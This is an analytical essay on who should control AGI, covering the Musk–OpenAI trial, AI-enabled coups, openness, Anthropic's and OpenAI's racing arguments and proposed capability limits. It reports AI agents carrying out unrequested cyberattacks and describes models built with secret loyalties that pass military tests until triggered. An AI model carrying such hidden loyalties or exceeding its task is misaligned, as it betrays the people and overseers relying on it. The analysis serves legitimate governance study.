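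The trial began in Oakland in April 2026. In opening statements, OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had wanted a for-profit company all along, had stopped his $5 million quarterly donations midway through the negotiations, and cared about beating Google rather than keeping OpenAI a nonprofit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Brockman then described the meeting in late August 2017 at which the founders discussed control. Musk had just given each of them a Tesla Model 3, which Brockman took as an attempt to win their favor (AIChief, *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*).

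Brockman also testified that Musk said he deserved a majority stake because of his business experience and needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. LBC reported that Musk would decide for himself when to give up full control. Musk stormed out when the others refused him absolute control, according to The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*, which quotes Brockman as saying, "I actually thought he was going to hit me".

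Altman's testimony raised the question of succession. Musk had said he wanted control only in the early days but wouldn't commit to that in a contract. When the others asked what would happen if he died while in control, he said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Even people who trusted Musk completely would have had to consider who might inherit control from him.

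Brockman and Altman were defendants, and Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, so they had strong reasons to make Musk look bad. The remark about Musk's children and the near-violence rest on their word. The more important claim, that Musk sought a degree of control that only he could end, is much better supported, because he set out the terms in his own email of September 2017. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Altman also told the jury that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. That principle applies to Altman too, and other witnesses raised doubts about his honesty.

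On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed the claims. The verdict rested on a three-year statute of limitations and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict form covered only timing, according to The Decoder (2026).

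Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and announced the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge had suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date the time limit ran out was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Because the verdict was about the time limit, neither side can cite it as a ruling on whether the founders' early promises bound them.

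### How a few people could seize power with obedient AI

Sutskever and Brockman warned of a dictatorship without explaining how the head of a technology company would come to rule anyone. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar work through the steps in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the fact that seizing power has always required many people's help. In Moscow in August 1991, for example, the plotters had tanks in the streets, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. AI could remove the need for this help in several ways.

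A head of state could use AI to take unchecked power openly. The government first replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems because they are cheaper or because a rival country is doing the same. The leader then pushes for systems that put the leader's orders above the law. Once enough of the army consists of such systems, nobody is left to refuse an illegal order. Strikes and protests also lose much of their force because the state no longer depends on the strikers.

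The head of an AI company would more likely need to work in secret, using the hidden loyalties that Davidson and Hadshar also worry about in their work on a single Western project. Suppose AI systems already do most of the company's research. The chief executive tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the chief executive, and those models build the same loyalty into the generation after that. In principle, no other person ever has to know. Eventually the company sells a model to the armed forces, and it passes their tests and behaves perfectly until the chief executive wants to use its loyalty.

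A small group could also keep the best AI to itself. Executives or officials might restrict a powerful new model on plausible security grounds, then use huge numbers of copies for political strategy, hacking and weapons design. Taking over part of an automated military might be enough to seize power, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the remaining forces stayed out of the way. Exclusive access would also make the other two routes easier, because the AI could advise a president on which safeguards to weaken or help a company hide a loyalty from its auditors.

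Better methods for making AI obedient would prevent a loss of control, but they could make any of these coups easier. That risk is the strongest reason to care who controls AGI even if researchers solve the technical problem of making it safe.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train their models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and that they apply this rule inside the company, including to its leaders. They also propose that outside experts check the models for secret loyalties, and that developers share their most powerful systems with several independent parties so that no small group has sole access. They recommend that governments make rules against building official AI systems to be loyal to individual leaders, oversee the leading developers more closely, and buy military AI from more than one supplier. If a country bought its drones from three companies,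 a chief executive whose company had built in a secret loyalty would gain control of at most part of the fleet.

These safeguards would be hard to get right. A model that refuses illegal orders has to decide what is illegal, and in a constitutional crisis both sides claim to be acting legally. A model that sometimes refuses its operators is also harder to correct if its judgement is bad. Audits may fail if the company has much better AI than its auditors, which is one good argument for keeping several developers at similar levels of capability.

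The coup argument also depends on how much force governments hand over to machines. A company with highly capable models but no weapons would still have to acquire weapons, and a state that kept human soldiers in important positions would be much harder to take over. *AI-Enabled Coups* makes a convincing case that such a coup is possible, but we can't infer how likely it is from the mechanisms alone.

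### Whether to give AGI to everyone

If AGI is dangerous in the hands of a few people, giving it to everyone seems natural. Musk and Altman made a similar argument in interviews when OpenAI launched, saying they expected many AIs in the hands of mostly decent people to restrain the occasional bad actor. Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published a long reply, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015).

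Alexander thought that AI might go from below human ability to far above it very quickly, and that controlling such a system would take careful preparation. If everything is open, anyone can take a careful laboratory's designs and skip the tests, so the most careless developer determines how fast development goes. Alexander granted that if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, openness would be valuable because it would stop a sole owner from gaining too much power. But he didn't think those conditions held, and he compared publishing AI research to publishing the design of nuclear weapons.

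On 2 January 2016 Hassabis sent the essay to Musk. In the email, a court exhibit that Internal Tech Emails (2026) transcribed with his name on it, he asks whether Musk realises that open-sourcing AI is no "panacea" for safety and "may increase the risk to the world". Hassabis was not neutral, since he ran the laboratory that OpenAI wanted to catch up with, but that does not weaken his argument.

Three weeks after OpenAI announced its founding, Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever largely conceded the point. He wrote that if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI. The "Open" in its name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and "it's totally OK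 to not share the science", although sharing it would help with recruiting in the meantime. Musk agreed, answering "Yup".

Sutskever's reply answers Alexander's objection fairly well, but it gives up much of the protection openness was supposed to provide. If OpenAI keeps the science and shares the benefits, whoever runs OpenAI decides what counts as a benefit and who receives it. That brings back the problem he and Brockman raised with Musk the following year.

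The choice between secrecy and openness depends partly on whether defence can keep up with attack. If AI helps a thousand people patch their software and one person break into it, wide access may make everyone safer, but it wouldn't help against something like Bostrom's engineered microorganism. The speed of progress matters too. Defenders have some time to prepare if public models trail the best private ones by months and each step is small, but they may have none if one step goes from a useful assistant to a superintelligence.

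*AI-Enabled Coups* suggests a middle option between a single controller and copies for everyone, in which several independent parties have access, perhaps including courts, legislatures and outside auditors. A developer can provide this by running the model on its own computers and letting others use it, so a thief or terrorist can't simply download it. This seems better than either extreme, but it works only if the developer can't withdraw access whenever it likes, because a company that can cut off someone designing a virus can also cut off a court that is investigating the company.

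## The case for a safety-minded developer at the front of the race

OpenAI's founders hoped that a rival laboratory would stop Google from controlling AGI alone. Anthropic, which launched in 2021, justifies competing by arguing that a developer that takes the dangers seriously can make the whole industry safer, provided its systems are about as capable as anyone's.

The company first made this argument in 2023, with most of the emphasis on research. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan said at the time that a shortage of experiments on frontier models, the most capable in existence, was badly holding up safety work. Building such models costs a great deal, so the company needed investors and customers. In its newer documents, the company keeps this reasoning but writes more about influencing rivals.

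### Anthropic's argument in four premises

The current version is spread across Claude's constitution and several essays by Dario Amodei, most recently *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It comes to this:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not any one careful developer abstains.
2. Developers differ in how careful they are, and the difference affects how dangerous the result is.
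3. A careful developer at the front can do better safety research, set practices that rivals copy, and help governments write better laws.
4. These gains outweigh the danger it adds by speeding up the field.

Askell and Carlsmith state the first premise as a condition, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", which is hard to dispute for a single company. If Anthropic had closed at the end of 2026, OpenAI and Google would still have been at the frontier, with Chinese developers some months behind. The premise is easier to dispute for all the companies together, or for governments that could stop them all. It also leaves out timing, since AI that arrived in 2032 instead of 2028 would still have arrived, but people trying to make it safe would have had four more years.

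On the second premise, Amodei argues that the chance of disaster from building AI depends on developers' choices. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

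In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a careful developer might fail almost as often as a careless one.

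The third premise combines three claims, and the evidence for them varies. The research claim is the most straightforward. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares studying the safety of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models could not deceive or cheat in any significant way. Today's models can, so researchers can learn much more from them. But this is an argument for having access to frontier models, which doesn't require building one. Anthropic now gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Evaluators still need a company's permission, though, both to get that access and to try a new training method on a frontier model.

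Amodei calls the claim about rivals the "Race to the Top". Suppose an engineer has offers from two companies and chooses Anthropic because it publishes detailed reports on its models' risks. Amodei asks recruits like this to tell the other company why they turned it down. He says that after a few such messages, that company almost always becomes much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. This is plausible, since AI companies compete fiercely for staff, but Amodei doesn't name any company or practice, so outsiders can't check it.

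In one public example of rapid copying, Amodei committed Anthropic on 12 September 2026 to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman soon said OpenAI would give evaluators access too (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). But OpenAI had other reasons to agree. A swarm of its AI agents had recently carried out unrequested cyberattacks in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. An Anthropic researcher had also resigned with a public warning that week, and members of Congress were angry. Anthropic's example may have had more influence on which safeguard OpenAI chose than on whether it chose one at all.

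Anthropic supported bills in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei went further and called for compulsory outside testing, with government power to block a dangerous model's release. A frontier company knows which tests are practical, but it also has a stake in the rules. Berkowitz quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said Amodei was making a case to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Anthropic's self-interest is a good reason for legislators to get advice from people who don't sell AI, but it doesn't make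 the proposals bad, and a power to block releases would apply to Anthropic's models too.

None of this requires Anthropic to reach AGI first. Amodei writes that the Race to the Top is not about finishing a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. He thinks the strategy works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. Mowshowitz uses this concession against him, arguing that a company that can influence its rivals from second place has less reason to try to be first.

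### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter makes much the same case for OpenAI. It says the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. But if another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project gets close to AGI first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

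The promise follows from the reason for competing. Suppose two careful laboratories are a month apart, and a careless one is six months behind them. If the two careful ones compete, the leader can spend barely a month on extra safety work before losing its place. If the runner-up joins the leader instead, they have six months for that work before the careless laboratory catches up.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an earlier statement of its strategy, cited the clause as one way the company's structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome. The Charter still contained the clause in June 2026, but the new principles Altman published in April omit it, and Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. It would therefore be unwise to rely on the promise.

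The conditions were always hard to meet, because OpenAI would have to admit that a rival was ahead and judge that the rival shared its values. The clause also doesn't cover a tie. In June, Amodei thought "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" was likely if current trends continued for another year or two, so Anthropic might well claim to meet the two-year condition. OpenAI could claim the same, and with the two companies nearly level, neither would have to assist the other.

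Standing aside would also conflict with the reason for founding OpenAI, which was to create a counterweight. OpenAI could not remain one if it joined the leading project. According to Euronews, Altman has compared AGI to a "ring of power" and says the answer is to share it broadly so that nobody has the ring. Under the clause, however, OpenAI would help another project build AGI.

### When does one more careful developer help?

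Some invented numbers show what Anthropic's argument depends on. Suppose four developers are equally likely to reach AGI first, and only one is careful. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful developer wins and 30% if any of the others does. The overall risk is then 25% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 30%).

Now suppose a second careful developer enters and all five have an equal chance of winning. The chance that the winner is careful rises from 25% to 40%, and the overall risk falls to 22% (0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30%). But the newcomer also tightens the race, so every developer cuts some testing. If this adds 2 percentage points to the risk from each developer, the total is 24%, and the newcomer has still reduced the risk. If it adds more than 3 points, everyone would have been safer without the newcomer. At 5 points, for example, the total is 27%.

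The break-even point is the increase in the chance of a careful winner multiplied by the difference in risk between a careless winner and a careful one. Here that is 0.15 × 20 points, or 3 points. The table shows what happens if the assumptions change.

| Invented case | Risk without the newcomer | Risk with the newcomer, ignoring added pressure | Break-even pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful developers carry a 10% risk, others 30% | 25% | 22% | 3 points |
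| Careful developers carry a 25% risk, others 30% | 28.75% | 28% | 0.75 points |
| The newcomer never wins, but its example cuts the careless developers' risk to 26% | 25% | 22% | 3 points |
| The newcomer has an equal chance of winning and also sets that example | 25% | 19.6% | 5.4 points |

If Mowshowitz is right that even Anthropic's standards are far too low, the second row is more accurate, and a little extra pressure makes entry harmful. The third row is closest to the Race to the Top. A modest improvement by three careless rivals does as much good as adding another careful contender, so Amodei can say that winning is not the point.

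The example leaves out the danger of AGI arriving sooner, when governments and outside researchers are less prepared. It also treats the added pressure as a fixed number, whereas researchers use formal models of races to study how it depends on the number of competitors and the gaps between them. Nobody has good estimates of the real figures, so a confident answer in either direction is suspect.

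### Should democracies lead?

Amodei makes a similar argument about countries. In a 2024 essay he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. It would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep adversaries from getting advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The coalition would use its AI to achieve military superiority, while offering a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually even its adversaries would do better to accept the offer than to compete. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies keeping the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

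Amodei's June 2026 essay keeps most of this plan. He imagines a country with 100 million AI geniuses assigning 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to making drones, and so on. He writes that a country three years behind might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Coalition members would share chips, deny them to adversaries, defend one another and reject the use of AI for repression. Each would keep its sovereignty, and other countries could join by meeting the coalition's standards.

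Amodei's view of speed has changed much more. Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026 he still thought slowing down was impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. By September he wanted companies to slow the improvement of their models, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because a more capable version of the swarm in the Hugging Face incident could have caused a catastrophe. He still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He now wants democracies to slow their own development and stay ahead mainly by restricting China's access to chips. This is more coherent than trying to be both fast and careful, but it depends heavily on the chip controls working.

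#### Tegmark's reply

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who also works on AI safety, objected that the 2024 version assumes the winner will be able to control what it builds. He called the entente a "suicide race" because he thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so both sides would lose if either one finished. He also thought the plan would virtually guarantee that China raced too, with each side cutting corners on safety.

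Tegmark is right that the plan needs a solution to the control problem, but Amodei thinks careful developers can find one in time. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He answers the charge that racing is pointless by arguing that a dictatorship with obedient AI soldiers and surveillance might last forever. If that is likely enough, a country might reasonably accept some risk of losing control of AI to prevent such a dictatorship.

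The two risks are connected, because a dictator can use AI to stay in power only if the AI obeys. So two people could agree that a controllable Chinese superintelligence would be terrible and still disagree about the entente, because one of them doubts that anyone will be able to control a superintelligence.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that if the United States goes slowly, there is a 20% chance that someone loses control of AI. If nobody does, the United States and China are equally likely to win. If the United States races, the chance of losing control doubles to 40%, but China's chance of winning if nobody loses control falls to 20%. Suppose also that a Chinese victory always leads to permanent dictatorship. Going slowly then ends in one disaster or the other 60% of the time (20% + 0.8 × 50%), and racing does so 52% of the time (40% + 0.6 × 20%). If both disasters are equally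 bad, racing is the better choice.

But if only half of Chinese victories lead to permanent dictatorship, the totals become 40% for going slowly and 46% for racing, which favors going slowly, as Tegmark argues. The comparison would also favor going slowly if racing made a loss of control nearly certain. Tegmark's argument is strongest for people who believe it would, and much weaker for those who think control is difficult but achievable.

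Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. The question is fair, because Amodei's example has Marines fighting an army three years behind in AI, while the leading American and Chinese models in 2026 are only months apart. A gap of months could produce that kind of superiority only if AI research became much faster, and Bauschard asks why the United States would still control AI powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant.

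Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead over China. American development should resume only if China seems determined to race regardless, and then proceed as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland would therefore accept something like Amodei's plan as a last resort. This order seems better than Amodei's if a pause can be short and reversible, because it tests whether China would cooperate before assuming that it wouldn't.

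A democratic victory helps only if the winner remains a democracy. Without rules on military AI, the coalition could defeat foreign autocracies and then produce one of its own. Amodei shares this worry, and wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and put military AI under the oversight of courts and legislatures.

### Does a careful newcomer speed up everyone else?

The weakest part of Anthropic's case is the claim that the good it does outweighs the harm of speeding up the race. Amodei admits a "real tension", because a leading company can do more to get others to improve, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and says it has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic makes such sacrifices only sometimes. Even frequent sacrifices wouldn't prove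 the claim, because a company can give up a lot of revenue and still make the race faster than it would have been without the company.

A strong newcomer can speed up its rivals. It takes their customers, so they release new models sooner. It also shows them which products and methods work, and its success encourages investors to put more money into the whole industry. Karpf notes that before its share offering, Anthropic was talking about a potential market of $30 trillion. Investors who believe that figure have a reason to fund Anthropic's competitors too.

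OpenAI's history is the clearest warning that a safety-minded developer can speed up its rivals. Its founders wanted a safer alternative to Google and meant it to restrain Google's laboratory, DeepMind. Seven years later, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT made DeepMind move faster and led its head, Demis Hassabis, to talk of "wartime".

The best defence of Anthropic is that much of the acceleration it is blamed for would have happened anyway. Its founders had worked at OpenAI, and if they had stayed, they might have made OpenAI faster instead. Some of its investors would also have funded other AI companies. But Anthropic probably still added some speed, because by 2026 it was one of the two companies setting the pace, and without it OpenAI would have had a more comfortable lead.

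Amodei argues for slowing down on the grounds that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. He includes Anthropic among the companies where this is happening, so by his account Anthropic is helping to cause the acceleration that worries him.

It seems that one company can speed up the field alone but needs its rivals' agreement to slow it down much, so a careful leader may be unable to make up for any acceleration it causes. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone, and that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to support an international framework for slowing development. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (2026) likewise notes that Amodei's proposed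 limits depend on coordination across the industry. Voluntary delays by one company may also achieve little. Lifland estimates that delaying a model's initial training by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

### Every newcomer can make the same argument

DeepMind's founders thought they were the right people to build AGI. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Herbst (2026) writes in *The Clause That Can’t Fire* that the companies' chief executives don't trust one another and that each "thinks he's the safe pair of hands". They can't all be much safer than the rest, and the argument that the safest developer should lead can mislead a sincere founder as easily as a cynical one.

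Suppose four equally careful developers are competing, and each would carry a 25% risk of catastrophe if it won. A newcomer is no more careful but believes its own risk would be 15 points lower. It expects a one-in-five chance of winning, so it thinks entering will reduce the overall risk by 3 points (15 ÷ 5). It correctly expects the extra competition to add 2 points to everyone's risk. It enters because it still expects a net reduction of 1 point.

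A second newcomer makes the same mistake. With six developers, it expects to do 2.5 points of good (15 ÷ 6), so it enters too. A third expects about 2.1 points (15 ÷ 7) and also enters. A fourth would expect less than 2, so it stays out. By then the real risk has risen from 25% to 31%, although each newcomer entered because it believed it was making the world safer.

Countries that consider themselves more responsible than their rivals can make the same mistake. To avoid it, a newcomer needs evidence, beyond its own good intentions, that it is much more careful than the developers already in the race. Rivals are hardly neutral judges of that, but if outside experts with full access had estimated the advantage at 5 points instead of 15, even the first newcomer in this example should have stayed out.

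## The case against racing, whoever leads

Opponents of racing think who leads matters less than how much safety everyone gives up to get ahead. A careful developer in a close race still has to keep up with its rivals, and a democracy that rushes can lose control of its AI just as a dictatorship can. If they are right, looking for ways to slow everyone down is more useful than arguing over which company or country deserves to win.

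Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself and expects to win. They oppose the idea that a country, usually the United States, should make speed its main aim in AI and resist any rule that would slow its own developers, while trying to slow other countries' developers. They grant that AGI may be close, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive advantage, and that other countries may be racing for it.

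### The costs of racing and the value of winning

Their first claim is that racing costs more than its supporters think. They list five ways in which AI could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- AI with the wrong goals takes over.
- Someone uses obedient AI to dominate the world.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival's project.
- A series of smaller shocks ends in the collapse of society.
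- People hand power to AI little by little because their competitors are doing so.

Solving the technical problem of alignment removes only the first. The others call for treaties, laws and stronger institutions, which AI can speed up only to a limited extent. A better model might help draft a treaty, but two governments would still need time to negotiate it.

Racing also weakens the safety research that is supposed to make the race survivable. Much of this research consists of tests that show when a model is too dangerous to develop further or release, and a developer that won't stop because it would fall behind gains little from them. Amodei is right that safety researchers need frontier models, but they also need time to study them, and racing reduces that time. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers who would have had eight months to study the best available model before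 a more capable one replaced it have only four.

The second claim is that winning may be worth less than it seems. An AI at level 30 on some scale of ability might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A large lead is also hard to keep. In 2025 AI companies generally ranked at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, and only the top level would reliably stop the best-resourced states from stealing a model. A country about to lose could also sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres. If AI started improving itself very quickly, a small lead might become decisive, but the developer would then be more likely to lose control of the AI and gain no advantage.

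The third claim is that there are better options, mainly international cooperation and perhaps deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how each claim changes the choice facing two countries. The numbers are one country's payoffs, and only their order matters.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The view of racing's supporters | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
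| Racing costs more | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings its own benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. The last row is a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing stops being the dominant strategy in the third row, which is true only of strict dominance. A country that races there still does just as well as it would by holding back if its rival holds back (3 against 3), and better if its rival races (1 against 0), so it has no reason to hold back. The first two claims therefore aren't enough without the third, that cooperation is good enough to justify some risk of betrayal.

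### Why a decisive prize makes racing more dangerous

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the main argument for racing are also reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If both are true, a country has to get past three dangers in turn to win, and the prospect of such an advantage makes each of them worse.

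The first danger is war. Superintelligence would be decisive only if it could defeat nuclear deterrence, because nobody can dictate terms to a country that can still destroy their cities. China and Russia would therefore see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack its data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, betting that the United States wouldn't start a nuclear war over a limited strike. Talk of an "eternal 1991", as in Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies, gives them more reason to worry.

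Better security doesn't solve this problem. A rival that can steal the research keeps up, and one that can't has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States might avoid the problem, none of them promising. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing. The United States might hide the project, but the enormous data centres would be hard to conceal. Or its rivals might think they could win, but the race would then be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

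The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it, so a decisive prize makes losing control as bad as possible. It also makes losing control more likely, because the system would have to surpass every other country's AI, which probably means its abilities would grow extremely fast. Methods for controlling one version might fail on the next, leaving researchers little time to invent new ones. A race also draws people and computing power away from that work.

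Even if the system obeyed, the winning country's checks and balances might not survive. Whichever company, project leader or security agency controlled the system would have the same advantage over the rest of the country that the country had over the rest of the world. The coup problem would arise again, even though the country had built the system to protect its democracy. A rushed project would also be secret, so legislatures and courts would have little say over which orders the system should refuse.

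This argument works well against people who want to race because they believe the winner would gain a decisive advantage, since they can't give up that belief without giving up their reason to race. It works less well against a government that wants better AI than China for ordinary economic and military reasons. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and say a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. But the Chinese government might find it hard to tell the two apart, because both would involve large data centres and increasingly capable models.

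The argument also applies to a careful leader. Going slowly mainly reduces the risk of losing control of the AI. If a slow American project was still heading towards a decisive weapon, it would frighten China and leave a few people in charge of that weapon. Avoiding those two dangers requires an agreement about what anyone may build and who controls it.

### How Szilárd and Ellsberg misjudged their rivals

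Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think countries were racing to AGI in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and many leading models were free to download. They feared that a country that believed it was in a race would start racing and push its rival to do the same. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes two occasions when brilliant people wrongly believed they were in a race.

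The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start work on an atomic bomb. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and Germany seemed likely to stay ahead. The resulting Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. But Germany had decided against a large bomb programme in June 1942, six months before the first chain reaction in Chicago. Its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the materials and workers elsewhere.

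In late 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, learned that Germany had no bomb to deter, and resigned. He was the only scientist to do so, and a threat of deportation kept him from telling his colleagues why.

Daniel Ellsberg started at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, in the summer of 1958. Secret estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have several hundred intercontinental missiles, enough to destroy most American bombers before they could take off. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks that summer and didn't join RAND's generous pension plan, because he didn't expect to live long enough to use it. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four missiles, against about forty American ones. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he boasted of turning them out "like sausages".

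Belfield thinks these fears may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade and the build-up of intercontinental missiles by about five years. Both figures are guesses about what would have happened otherwise. The evidence of how the mistakes lasted so long is better. The army and navy had doubted the missile gap, but officials sidelined their views, and the 1961 estimate was too secret for most people to see. Ellsberg later blamed his security clearances, because the secret estimates had seemed so authoritative that he and his colleagues spent years on the wrong problem.

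Two readers of the post raised good objections. One thought it suffered from hindsight, since it was reasonable to guard against a Nazi bomb given so much uncertainty in 1939. The other pointed out that two chosen cases can't show that people usually overestimate their rivals, and that people sometimes underestimate them. The United States, for example, expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. Belfield largely agreed with both readers, and said the post was a cautionary tale, not an estimate of how often such mistakes happen. Belfield found it more telling that neither build-up stopped once people learned the truth.

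The warning applies better to the United States and China than to OpenAI and Anthropic, which can test each other's products and know that they are close. It is much harder to know whether China's government is sprinting towards superintelligence. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* reported in September 2026 that China was promoting cooperation and objected to treating AI governance as a contest that China must not win, but its government might say that whether or not it was sprinting. Belfield recommends looking for physical and financial evidence, such as where advanced chips go, how much governments spend, and whether top researchers suddenly stop publishing.

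### Proposals for common limits

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a way for developers to slow down together. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a shared measure of how capable models are and published OpenAI's own scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that doing so would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

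Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th piece of text before seeing it, the model's loss is the average of −ln pᵢ, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct next word a 1 in 20 chance has a perplexity of 20 and a loss of about 3.0. If it improves to 1 in 10, its perplexity falls to 10 and its loss to about 2.3. Under Pachocki's proposal, each developer would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

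Altman and Brockman backed this measure in their 30 November call for evolving limits. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wrote they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They proposed that the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. They argued that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and said OpenAI's own pause in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

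This is closer to limiting the speed of the race than ending it. Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and say competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Someone who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence would object that limits that keep loosening only delay the disaster.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He agreed on the need to keep AI from improving itself without human oversight, but saw three problems with using loss as a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving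 scientific problems. Reinforcement learning doesn't affect the loss from the first stage, so a company close to the limit could stop that stage early and put the computing power it saved into the second. Its model might become much better at AI research while its official loss stayed the same.

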